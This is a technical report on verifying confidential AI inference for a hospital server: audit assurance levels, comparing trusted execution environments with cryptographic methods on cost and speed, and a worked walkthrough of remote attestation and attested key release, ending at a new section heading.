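Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how much confidence an outside audit of an AI developer can give. The scale runs from time-limited audits of a single system to continuous verification that can withstand deception. Several of them work for organizations that assess AI systems and could gain work if developers adopted the scale.

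At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The paper calls this the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for developers of the most capable models. At AAL-2, auditors see more nonpublic information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole organization. The paper recommends this as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

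At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors assume less than at the lower levels and examine the full range of relevant systems and procedures. At AAL-4, they can rule out material deception by the company. According to the paper, neither level was yet technically or organizationally feasible in January 2026.

Depending on the audit's scope and level, access could include the model's internals, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance documents and interviews with staff. The most sensitive material might be limited to a few auditors working on the company's premises. The paper also proposes different schedules for different parts of an audit. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, return after a major release or serious incident, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically.

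Security levels measure how well a system is protected, and assurance levels measure how strong an auditor's evidence is for a finding about that system. A developer could install every SL4 measure but show an auditor only the paperwork, so the system would be strong and the evidence weak. At another company, an auditor could spend months on site and establish beyond reasonable doubt that the system could stop only amateur attackers. A certificate should therefore state both the attacker the system can stop and the assurance level, because averaging them into a single grade would hide the difference between these cases.

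The scales do interact when the attacker works for the company under audit. If the claim is that the cloud company's staff can't read records, an AAL-1 audit relies on evidence from those same staff. Attestation avoids this problem for the software, but not for the company's procedures. MITRE's *CRAF Annex A Compliance Control Mapping* (2026) covers only technical controls and describes organizational and administrative ones as beyond what a machine can attest.

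### Two claims for the hospital's server

The hospital and the developer might ask a certifier for this claim about a dishonest cloud administrator:

> While the server is processing a patient's record, a cloud company employee who controls the host's software and management tools but has no physical access to the server cannot read the record, the answer or the model's weights. The claim applies to the hardware, firmware and software on the attached list, and assumes that nobody has stolen the chip makers' signing keys. It expires on June 30, 2027, or earlier if anything on the list changes or someone publishes a working attack.

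The certifier would need:

- Fresh attestations from the main processor and all eight GPUs, showing approved software, protected mode switched on and debugging features switched off. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2025) requires software in a TEE to send data only to accelerators that have passed attestation and have a TEE of their own.
- A review of the loader's source code, including its logs and performance statistics, and a repeat build that matches the measurement.
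- A trace of one record's path, showing that the hospital's encryption ends inside the TEE and not in the cloud company's software.
- The key service's release policy and a list of everyone who can change it, with no cloud employees on the list.
- The results of an attempt by testers with full administrator rights to read a planted record and a planted set of weights.
- Staff and door-access records showing that the people who administer the host can't enter the server room.

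The last item is easy to overlook. The claim excludes physical access, so it would not protect the hospital from an administrator who also had a key to the room. Checking whether any administrator has such access requires nonpublic records from the cloud company, so this check is closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1.

The claim doesn't cover the developer, which writes the loader. If the hospital also wants protection from the developer, it needs a separate claim.

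For an attacker who can touch the server, the certifier would change the description of the attacker and keep the rest:

> While the server is processing a patient's record, an attacker who can open the server, attach equipment to it and control the host's software cannot read the record, the answer or the model's weights.

This claim needs all the technical evidence above, plus:

- Laboratory results for the same models of processor, memory and GPU, from testers who tried to read protected data and extract signing keys with attached equipment. The chip makers' own assurances aren't enough, since their threat models exclude physical attacks and researchers have demonstrated such attacks on current processors.
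- Proof that the eight GPUs encrypt the data they send one another. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic does not supply this, because it treats the accelerator as a single device and leaves the links between accelerators out of scope.
- Evidence that the chips detect tampering and respond, for example by erasing their keys.
- Records of who has had custody of the server since manufacture, and an inspection for added or altered parts.

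A successful physical attack could also undermine the administrator claim. Someone who extracted a signing key from a processor could forge the attestations on which that claim relies, or give the key to an administrator who had never entered the room.

If the laboratory tests fail, the certifier should refuse the physical-access claim. It could instead certify that guards, locks and cameras prevent anyone from opening the server unobserved. That claim depends on the honesty of whoever runs the building. The certifier would need something like AAL-4 to rule out the cloud company letting an attacker in and hiding the visit.

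## Choosing between protected hardware and cryptographic computation

If the server's chips fail the laboratory tests, the hospital and the developer could consider three cryptographic methods that don't depend on secure chips: homomorphic encryption, secure multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs. All are much slower than a TEE, and none does everything a TEE does.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidentiality from computational integrity, the assurance that an output came from running a given program on a given input. The hospital needs both, because it wants privacy and assurance that the diagnosis comes from the model it is paying for.

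### Protected hardware

A TEE can protect both the records and the weights, as long as the chip makers are trustworthy and nobody has broken the chips' security. The slowdown is small because the processor and GPUs still do ordinary arithmetic on unencrypted numbers.

Most of the delay comes from moving data. A GPU can't read the confidential virtual machine's memory directly, so the processor encrypts the data and puts it in a shared buffer for the GPU to collect and decrypt. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured the effect on NVIDIA's B300 GPU. With protection on, large matrix multiplications ran at 99.8% of normal speed, but sustained transfers to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second.

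The weights cross this bottleneck only once, when the server loads them. However, a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step the processor sends the GPU a long series of short commands. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that protection increased the time per command from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds on NVIDIA's B200 GPU. vLLM, a widely used serving program, sent about 185 commands per step, so the delays added more than 2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. The delays can be reduced by recording the series once and having the GPU replay it after a single command. In a synthetic test, this cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

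In a server with eight GPUs, the GPUs also encrypt what they send one another, which reduced the speed of those links by 10 to 18%. Most of the delay comes from processing the prompt, so a longer answer spreads it over more tokens. With 1,024-token prompts, throughput (tokens produced per second) fell by 14.4% for 256-token answers and 1.1% for 2,048-token answers. Those figures came from single runs, and when Asad and Grunseid repeated the longer test, throughput fell by about 3%.

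NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of the performance of an unprotected system. Its own table shows losses between 1.0% and 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports measured losses of 4 to 8% for the previous generation of GPUs.

| Measured by | GPU and model | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
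| NVIDIA | B300, Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 with 229 billion parameters | About 3%, or 14% for short answers |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, 72-billion-parameter model, patched software | Under 1% on most requests |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, 8-billion-parameter model, standard software | 34–39% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, models with 26 to 35 billion parameters, default settings | 13–27% |
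| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters | 4–8% |

The independent results are close to NVIDIA's when the serving software is adapted for the protected mode, and much worse when it isn't. NVIDIA tested with adapted software. Yin and Wang used vLLM's default settings, which are designed to copy data while the GPU is computing. The protected mode doesn't allow this overlap, so the attempt wastes time. Without protection, throughput on a 27-billion-parameter model was 4,522 tokens per second. Protection reduced it by 21%, to 3,550, with the default settings, and by 9%, to 4,104, with one setting changed.

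"Independent" here means only independent of NVIDIA. Employees of Confidential.ai and Phala, both confidential computing companies, wrote the papers, and most of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs. Still, both papers explain the losses similarly, and Yin and Wang found almost no loss (1.1%) when requests arrived slowly enough that the server was not full. A hospital server may spend much of its time in that state.

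The papers disagree about whether data in the GPU's own memory is encrypted, which matters for the physical-access claim. Asad and Grunseid say it is, while Yin and Wang say access controls protect it instead. A certifier would have to find out which is true of the chips on the server.

Some customers could do without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 entirely on protected Intel processors. When the model fit on one processor, the protection reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased delays by up to 20%. For the 7-billion-parameter model and small workloads, a protected GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the processors. Their cost advantage disappeared as prompts got longer or the server handled more requests at once.

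### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it can't read. For example, a hospital can encrypt a patient record under its own key and have the server run an AI model on the encrypted record. Only the hospital can decrypt the result.

In a toy version of this, the secret key is 97. The hospital encrypts a number by adding a random multiple of 97, and decrypts by dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder. It might send 5 as 3,012 (5 + 31 × 97) and 8 as 1,172 (8 + 12 × 97). If the server adds these, it gets 4,184, which the hospital decrypts to 13. If it multiplies them, it gets 3,530,064, which the hospital decrypts to 40. The server has worked out 5 + 8 and 5 × 8 without knowing the 5, the 8 or either result.

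An attacker could easily break this toy scheme, so real schemes mix a small random error into every encrypted number. The errors grow as the server calculates and would eventually corrupt the answer, so the server regularly runs bootstrapping, a slow procedure that reduces the error without decrypting anything. Language models also use functions that aren't sums or products, which the server has to approximate with polynomials.

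Encrypted numbers also take up much more space. The settings in *Cachemir* (2026), a system for running Llama-3-8B, imply that an encrypted block of 32,768 numbers can take up about 29 megabytes. Unencrypted, those numbers would normally fit in 64 kilobytes.

*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) reports the best recent result for processing a prompt. Its implementation processed 128 tokens in about six minutes on one H100, 4.5 times as fast as the earlier system THOR on the same hardware.

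Writing an answer is harder because the server has to run the model again for every token. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) describes a system that does this without any help from the user. On H100s, it needed 544 seconds per token for GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million parameters. For Llama-3-8B, the paper projects about 26 minutes of bootstrapping per token with a context of just 32 tokens. The timings in *MOAI* (2026) for the same model are somewhat better, adding up to about 24 seconds of GPU time per layer, or 13 minutes per token over the model's 32 layers.

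With homomorphic encryption, the hospital can keep its records secret without trusting the chip makers or the cloud company, but it has to trust the mathematics, the software that encrypts the records and its own handling of the key. A certifier could check most of these without visiting the data center. *OpenPcc* points out that such systems protect the content of a prompt but not the information around it, such as who sent it.

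The technique fails two of the hospital case's other requirements. The server usually holds the weights unencrypted, as in *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025), so the cloud company could copy the model. To prevent this, the developer would have to run the model on its own machines or encrypt the weights too, which makes the arithmetic slower and the keys harder to manage. The paper also assumes that the server is "honest but curious", meaning that it may try to read the data but runs the agreed program. Encryption alone doesn't ensure that the server runs that program, so a dishonest company could run a cheaper model on the encrypted record, and the hospital would decrypt a plausible answer.

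### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation splits the data among several servers that compute jointly. No server can read the data unless it combines its part with the others'.

Suppose a hospital record contains the lab value 37, and two servers keep only the last two digits in their arithmetic. The hospital picks a random number, 82, and sends it to server A. It sends 55 to server B, because 82 + 55 = 137, which ends in 37. Each server sees only a random-looking number. The hospital splits a second value, 25, into 61 for A and 64 for B.

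To add the values, each server adds its own shares, without exchanging anything with the other server. A gets 43 (from 143) and B gets 19 (from 119). The hospital adds these to get 62, which is 37 + 25.

Multiplication is harder, because each server needs to multiply its shares by shares that the other one holds. A common solution uses random numbers prepared in advance. To multiply a secret value of 6 by a secret weight of 7, the servers might start with shares of two random numbers, 5 and 9, and of their product, 45. They jointly reveal only the differences, 6 − 5 = 1 and 7 − 9 = −2, which don't reveal the secrets because neither server knows the 5 or the 9. The servers can then calculate shares of 45 + (1 × 9) + (−2 × 5) + (1 × −2), which equals 42. Every multiplication requires fresh random numbers and an exchange of messages, although one exchange can cover many multiplications.

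A language model needs so many of these exchanges that the network can become the bottleneck. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) collects results from earlier systems. Two of those systems took about five and eight minutes per token with LLaMA-7B, and two others sent about 60 and 285 gigabytes between the parties. Newer designs use GPUs and do some of the work before the request arrives. *FuseFSS* (2026) gives each of two parties its own GPU but must generate new keys for every run of the model.

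This technique can hide both the records and the weights, and it needs no special chips. But the parties have to trust that the servers' operators won't collude. If the hospital split its record between two machines at the same cloud company, one administrator could put the pieces together. A certifier would have to check who owns the two operators, whether anyone works for both, and whether they rent space from the same supplier. *FuseFSS* also assumes that both servers follow the agreed steps, so it doesn't protect the hospital from a server that returns a false result. Other protocols can detect cheating, but they require more computing resources.

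### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show the hospital, without revealing the model's weights, that a particular model produced an answer. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights. The server runs the model, expresses the calculation as a very large set of equations, and sends a proof that they hold. Checking the proof takes much less computing than running the model.

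Many of these systems use a method called sumcheck, which Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe as one of the main building blocks. Suppose the server claims that *f*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + *y* + 3*xy* adds up to 9 over the four cases in which *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The hospital could add 0, 2, 1 and 6 itself, but the sums in a language model can have billions of terms. Instead, it can do this:

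1. The server adds up the cases for *y* only and sends the result, *g*(*x*) = 7*x* + 1. The hospital checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 1 + 8 = 9.
2. The hospital picks a random number, say 5, and works out that *g*(5) = 36. The server replies with *h*(*y*) = 16*y* + 10, its formula for *f*(5, *y*). The hospital checks that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = 10 + 26 = 36.
3. The hospital picks another random number, say 4, and works out that *h*(4) = 74. It compares this with *f*(5, 4), which is also 74.

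A server that falsely claimed a total of 10 would have to send a false formula in step 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a number chosen at random from billions would almost certainly expose the lie. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum with a billion terms needs about 30 rounds. In practice, the server derives the "random" numbers from a hash of its own messages, which lets it send the whole proof at once.

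To give the hospital a proof that is easy to check, the server has to account for every intermediate value in the model, using exact arithmetic that the fastest parts of a GPU weren't designed for. Until recently, this made proofs of large models impractical. Xia and colleagues list zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one 2,048-token pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. In late 2025, *DiFR* cited a general-purpose system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

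Generating proofs is now much faster. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100. It works with an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in around 20 seconds. Making the proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as processing the same text normally.

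In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 GPU. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens and cost 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including random choices between words and the point where the reply stops. FlashProve doesn't check random choices, and by default each of its proofs covers only one token of the reply. In *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Ticong reports that checking every token made no measurable difference to speed.

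Sable is not zero-knowledge, however. Solberg warns that about 20,000 of its proofs would leak a secret model's weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, which the hospital's developer also wants to keep secret. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that the time taken to make a proof might reveal something about the weights. FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens at once, which is too few for many patient records.

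Both systems prove an integer version of the model, which uses only whole numbers, because rounding in ordinary AI arithmetic can vary between runs and small differences can change the answer. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from the ordinary model matched the integer version's preferred token at every position. Sable's integer model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. But its integer versions of newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two general tests. The developer would therefore have to serve the integer version to the hospital and repeat its medical tests on that version.

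The biggest limitation for the hospital is that a zero-knowledge proof hides secrets only from the person checking it. If the cloud company's server makes the proof outside a TEE, the company can read both the record and the weights.

To believe a valid proof, the hospital has to trust the cryptography and the software that checks the proof, but not the chip maker or the cloud company. FlashProve proves key security properties of its protocol with Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, but it doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The hospital also needs to know that the published commitment belongs to the model it approved. A certifier could test the model, recompute the commitment and publish the test results and commitment together.

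Training takes more computation to prove. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, TEEs slowed training on eight GPUs by 10 to 13%. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids proving every step by checking how the finished model performs on text chosen by an auditor. One 512-token check took 16 to 131 seconds, depending on the model's size.

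### What one diagnosis would cost

Suppose that a doctor sends a record of 1,024 tokens and receives a diagnosis of 256 tokens, and that every GPU costs $3.60 an hour, or a tenth of a cent per second. The published measurements then give these rough costs:

| Technique | Model measured | Computing time | Cost per diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 229 billion parameters, eight B200s | 1.2 GPU-seconds | 0.12 cents |
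| TEE | Same | 1.4 GPU-seconds | 0.14 cents |
| FlashProve proof | 400 billion parameters, one H100 | 9 GPU-seconds extra | 0.9 cents extra |
| Sable proof | 32 billion parameters, one RTX PRO 6000 | 29 GPU-seconds extra | 2.9 cents extra |
| Homomorphic encryption | 8 billion parameters | 55 to 113 GPU-hours | $200 to $400 |
| Multi-party computation | 7 billion parameters | 21 to 34 hours | Not estimated |

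The first two rows use Asad and Grunseid's results with 32 requests running at once. The doctor would wait about 5.6 seconds with a TEE and 4.8 without one. For FlashProve, the record would have to be cut to 768 tokens to fit the limit. The Sable figure is calculated as if computation fell in proportion to the length of the text, which is probably too generous for short requests. The figures for homomorphic encryption cover only generating the answer, and the higher one includes only bootstrapping. The figures for multi-party computation come from older systems, and a modern one might be much faster.

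Even with these uncertainties, the differences are large enough to guide a choice. The TEE adds about 0.02 cents, or 17%, to the cost, which is too little to justify giving up protection for patient records. A proof costs several times as much as the answer, but still little compared with a doctor's time. Homomorphic encryption would take days to produce one diagnosis, even from a model much smaller than those in the first three rows.

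Proofs would be less practical for a company answering millions of routine questions. Proving would take roughly 50 to 100 times as many GPU-hours as processing the text, and the company might not be able to get enough chips.

### Combining techniques

The developer could run the prover inside the TEE, which would hide the record and the weights from the cloud company. The proof would show that the right model produced the answer. If someone later stole a chip maker's signing key, secrets might leak, but a false answer still could not pass the hospital's check.

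Proving only some of the answers would save money. At FlashProve's speed, proving one answer in 100 would add about 70 to 95% to the GPU time spent processing text, and proving one in 1,000 would add 7 to 9%. If a company secretly used a cheaper model for a tenth of its answers, checking proofs for 50 randomly chosen answers would have a 99.5% chance of catching it, provided the company didn't know beforehand which answers it would have to prove. Random checks therefore work against a company that is cutting costs, but they would probably miss a single altered answer, such as one particular patient's diagnosis.

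The developer could also prove a small but critical part of the system every time and leave the rest to the TEE. The misuse scanner is a good candidate, since the hospital wants to be sure that the scanner sends only permitted alerts. The proof could cover only the short program that turns the scanner's result into an alert. The hospital would still rely on attestation to show that the scanner had read the real prompt, because the proof would not cover that.

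Other systems sample within a single answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) runs the normal model and afterward proves randomly chosen pieces of its calculation, so it doesn't need an integer version of the model. Sampling reduces the work but weakens the guarantee. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. The full system is also still slow, taking 450 seconds of GPU time for a reply from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method that proves selected layers and has been tried on a 70-billion-parameter model.

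*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a method that gives up more of the guarantee to gain speed. The server commits to all its intermediate results and then reveals only those along a path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. But the method relies on an assumption about how different models' internal values differ, which is weaker support than standard cryptography provides. It also reveals the weights along the path, so it doesn't suit a model whose weights must stay secret.

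Developers without protected GPUs can split the model. *SpliTEE* (2026) keeps part of it in a protected main processor and sends the rest of the work to an ordinary GPU, with random noise added to hide the data. Split this way, a 4-billion-parameter model produced 800 tokens in up to 36 seconds, compared with almost 83 seconds when it ran entirely inside the processor's TEE. The noise reduces what the GPU's operator can learn but doesn't eliminate it. The hospital's server already has protected GPUs, so splitting the model there would weaken security unnecessarily.

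Homomorphic encryption may be useful for small jobs alongside a large model. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) uses it to look for jailbreaks in prompts that stay encrypted. This would let a developer check for misuse without reading the prompts, although the main model would still need protection of its own.

### When each technique is the right choice

A TEE is the right choice for the hospital's server if the parties are willing to trust the chip makers and can keep attackers away from the hardware. It is the only one of the four options that protects both the records and the weights of a large model at close to normal speed. If the server is in a building the parties don't trust, they should move it before considering cryptography instead.

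Proofs make sense when the parties disagree about which model produced an answer, or when a regulator allows only approved models. The model has to work well in integer form, and requests have to be short enough for the prover. If the prompts are also secret, the prover has to run in a TEE or on a machine owned by someone allowed to read them. Developers with public weights can use Sable now, while those with secret weights would have to accept FlashProve's lower length limit and reveal their architecture.

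Homomorphic encryption suits small, fixed calculations on data so sensitive that its owner won't trust any outside chip or company. The result must not be urgent, and the model's developer should run the server unless the weights are public. A simple risk score calculated overnight from a few dozen lab values could meet these conditions.

Multi-party computation is most useful when several organizations already have separate servers and good reasons not to collude. Three rival hospitals could use it to calculate how often a treatment fails across all their patients without showing one another their records. It would be a poor choice for the rented server, because the hospital and the developer would first have to find a second operator independent of the cloud company.

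## Building a protected AI server and checking its attestation

Once the hospital and the developer have chosen a TEE, the developer has to build the loader, start it on the rented server, and prove to both the hospital and the developer's own key service that the right program is running there. Neither can inspect the server directly, and the key service shouldn't release the key to the weights based only on the cloud company's assurance.

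### Attester, verifier and relying party

The RATS architecture from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet protocols, has standard names for the participants in attestation. In it, Birkholz and colleagues call the machine under examination the attester. The attester produces evidence about itself, which here means the signed attestations from its processor and GPUs. A verifier compares this evidence with a policy and gives an attestation result to the relying party, which uses it to decide whether to trust the machine.

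The server has two relying parties, the key service and the hospital's computer. Either could act as its own verifier, but according to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, it is unrealistic to expect every relying party to appraise complex evidence. The verifier also needs reference values and the chip manufacturers' endorsements of their chips, which the server can't supply about itself.

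The hospital might hire a specialist as its verifier. It should choose carefully, because a dishonest verifier could approve any machine, and if the cloud company ran the verifier, the hospital would again have to trust the cloud company.

*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), the main text of MITRE's draft framework, describes three ways to establish that evidence is genuine. The hospital can trace the signature directly to the chip maker's published root certificate, use a checking service run by the cloud company, or use one run by the chip maker. If it uses the chip maker's service, it must trust the company to run that service honestly as well as to make sound chips. The draft doesn't rank these options, but it suggests that end users, who usually haven't chosen the cloud company, will normally accept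 only the direct route. A server can also mix them, with a direct route for the processor and an online service for the GPUs. A hospital that accepts only the direct route would then have to find a way to check the GPU signatures itself.

### The Entity Attestation Token

Different chips report their state in different formats, which makes a verifier's job harder. Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues (2025), in *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, define a common format, which the IETF published as a proposed standard in April 2025. A token is a set of claims about a device, written either in JSON, a text format that people can read, or in CBOR, a compact binary format. A draft from the IETF (2024) gives a small example with five claims:

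| Claim | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| eat_nonce | MIDBNH28iioisjPy | A random value that shows the token is fresh |
| ueid | AgAEizrK3Q | In effect, the device's serial number |
| oemid | 76543 | The manufacturer |
| swname | Acme IoT OS | The software's name |
| swversion | 3.1.4 | The software's version |

This token would be too weak for the hospital, because a name and version number don't identify the code. Two builds could both be labeled "loader 3.1.4" even though one copies patient records. The hospital needs a token that also contains measurements.

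The standard leaves some choices open, such as the signing algorithm, so industry groups write profiles that specify them. The Open Compute Project, which publishes shared designs for data center equipment, has a profile for evidence from devices. It specifies the signing algorithm but doesn't establish whether anyone has checked the program that gathers the claims, so a token could follow the profile exactly and still contain false claims from a faulty program. Newer formats such as TRACE, which the confidential computing company OPAQUE (2026) announced in August, build on both RATS and the EAT.

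### Preparing the build

The developer first makes the loader's build reproducible, so that others can detect if the loader runs something other than the published source code. This can work for fairly large packages. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that two independent builds of an OPAQUE software kit matched across 5,948 files.

The developer, or a certifier that has examined the build, then publishes the reference values. An attacker who can't alter an approved program might try to alter the list of approved programs instead. A digital signature on the list stops outsiders from changing it, and a transparency log makes it hard for the developer to show different lists to the hospital and another customer. The IETF is drafting a standard format for such lists, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest.

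An insider with a valid login could still add a tampered program to the list. To limit the damage, Spina and colleagues split the list between two signers. The platform supplier signs the values for the operating system and the monitoring programs, and the customer, here the developer, signs those for its own applications. The verifier rejects any attempt by the customer to override the supplier's values. With this split, a dishonest employee of the developer could approve a bad loader but not a bad operating system, so someone outside the company still has to check the loader.

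### Starting the server and collecting evidence

When the server starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it. For example, the firmware hashes the operating system's kernel (its core), and the kernel hashes the loader. The hardware keeps a running total by combining each new hash with the previous total and hashing the result. Software can add to this total but can't remove anything from it. This process, called measured boot, prevents a tampered kernel from concealing the tampering, because the firmware records the kernel's hash before the kernel runs.

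Measured boot can miss programs that start later. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem on machines that run many packaged applications (containers). The company's attestations cover the machine's basic software, including the program that launches containers, but not the containers. Two containers with different code have the same attestation, so either could fetch the other's secrets from a key service that checked only the launch measurements. Confidential AI therefore had to create a separate identity for each workload.

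Once the loader is running, it generates a pair of encryption keys inside the TEE. Anyone may have the public key, but the private key stays in the TEE. The verifier then challenges the server with a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The server has to include the nonce in its attestation, so an attacker can't replay an old attestation.

The processor now signs a report containing the measurements, the nonce, a hash of the loader's public key and the firmware version. The signature prevents the cloud company from imitating a TEE with ordinary software. The version number guards against rollback, in which an attacker installs old firmware that the chip maker signed but that has a known flaw. The report also shows whether anyone has enabled debugging since the machine started, because debugging tools could let the host look inside the TEE.

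The processor's report doesn't show that the GPUs are protected, so each GPU has to sign its own report. This gives the GPU's model, its firmware and driver versions, and whether confidential computing mode is on. Under MITRE's draft, one failed GPU fails the whole server, and the result must state how many GPUs there are and the verdict for each. Otherwise the host of an eight-GPU server could submit seven good reports and leave out the eighth.

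The verifier also has to link these reports to each other, because the processor and the GPUs sign with keys from different manufacturers. A dishonest host could combine a genuine processor report with GPU reports from another session. To prevent this, the server calculates the GPUs' nonce from the same inputs as the processor's, such as the verifier's challenge and the hash of the loader's public key. The verifier repeats the calculation and rejects any GPU report with a different nonce.

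A matching nonce doesn't prove that the chips are in the same machine, since the host could forward the nonce to a protected GPU elsewhere. An examiner should also confirm that the GPU at the other end of the TEE's encrypted connection is the one that signed the report.

### Checking the policy, releasing the key and opening the channel

The verifier compares all this evidence with its policy to catch machines that are genuine but unacceptable, such as one with outdated firmware. Under the draft, a server fails if either its hardware or its loaded software fails, even if its other results are good.

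The result is only as reliable as the policy, so Spina and colleagues recommend including a hash of the policy in the evidence. An examiner could then read the policy once and later confirm that the verifier was still using it.

If the server passes, the key service sends it the key that decrypts the weights. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* uses this kind of attested key release to protect models from whoever runs the hardware. In Confidential AI's version, the key service runs in its own confidential virtual machine. A program with different code, or the same program started with different options, can get the encrypted weights but not the key. The cloud company therefore can't copy usable weights from the disk or load them into a program that writes them out. NVIDIA warns that its design doesn't fix vulnerabilities in the application, so a bug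 in an approved loader could still expose the weights.

The last step is to open an encrypted channel from the hospital to the TEE. An ordinary web certificate identifies the server's owner but doesn't show whether the connection ends inside a TEE. In a relay attack, the host gets a valid attestation from a real TEE, shows it to the hospital, and receives the records on another machine. The hospital's computer can detect this by checking whether the hash of the public key on its connection matches the hash in the attestation, because only the TEE has the matching private key.

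This check works only if nothing between the hospital and the TEE decrypts the traffic. Many data centers spread requests over several servers with load balancers, some of which decrypt each request and encrypt it again. Web firewalls and content delivery networks often do the same. Spina and colleagues write that this problem affects most real deployments. A developer can use a simpler load balancer that forwards the traffic without decrypting it, or add a second layer of encryption that ends inside the TEE. Some companies already use a second layer, but it has no standard yet.

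Resuming earlier sessions creates another weakness. TLS 1.3, the usual protocol for encrypted web connections, lets a returning client resume a session and send data immediately. An attacker could record that early data and replay it, possibly to a different server. When resuming a session, the hospital would also be relying on an old attestation. The draft requires servers to refuse early data on these connections and suggests limits on resuming sessions.

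Some designs exchange the attestation during the connection's opening handshake. A working group of the Confidential Computing Consortium has formally proved that some of these designs are vulnerable to relay attacks. Sending the attestation after the handshake avoids these attacks.

### One server passes and another fails

Suppose the cloud company starts two servers for the developer. On server B, someone has changed one line in the file of logging settings, so that the loader saves every prompt. All the other files are identical. Real hashes are usually 64 characters long, but these invented ones have four:

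| Item, in the order measured | Hash on A | Running total on A | Hash on B | Running total on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 3a7f | 91c4 | 3a7f | 91c4 |
| Kernel | c20e | 5d18 | c20e | 5d18 |
| Logging settings | 88b1 | e6f3 | 17da | 20a9 |
| Loader program | 4f65 | 7b2c | 4f65 | d871 |

The loader program has the same hash on both servers, but the final running totals differ because each total depends on everything before it. The published reference value is 7b2c.

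The key service, acting as its own verifier, sends each server a nonce and checks the reply:

| Check | Requirement | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | The number just sent | 6e02, correct | f519, correct |
| Processor's signature | Traces to the chip maker | Valid | Valid |
| Firmware version | 12 or later | 12 | 12 |
| Debugging | Off | Off | Off |
| GPU signatures | Valid for all 8 | 8 | 8 |
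| GPUs in protected mode | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Nonce in the GPU reports | Matches the recalculated value | 8 match | 8 match |
| Final measurement | 7b2c | 7b2c | **d871** |
| Result | | Pass | **Fail** |

Server A receives the key to the model's weights, encrypted so that only its TEE can open it. Server B has only the encrypted weights, so it can't run the model. Before sending a patient's record, the hospital's computer repeats the check with its own nonce and compares the public keys.

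The final measurement shows that something on server B has changed but not what. To identify the change, the key service can request the list of individual hashes and recalculate the final measurement from it. Server B's list gives d871, which matches the signed report, and its third entry is 17da instead of 88b1. If server B sent server A's list to hide the change, the result would be 7b2c, which would not match the signed report.

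The check would also reject a harmless change. If someone had edited the file to fix a security flaw, server B would fail the check until the developer published a new reference value. In an emergency, the developer may be tempted to approve the new build before anyone has examined it.

### From one Hopper GPU to several Blackwell GPUs

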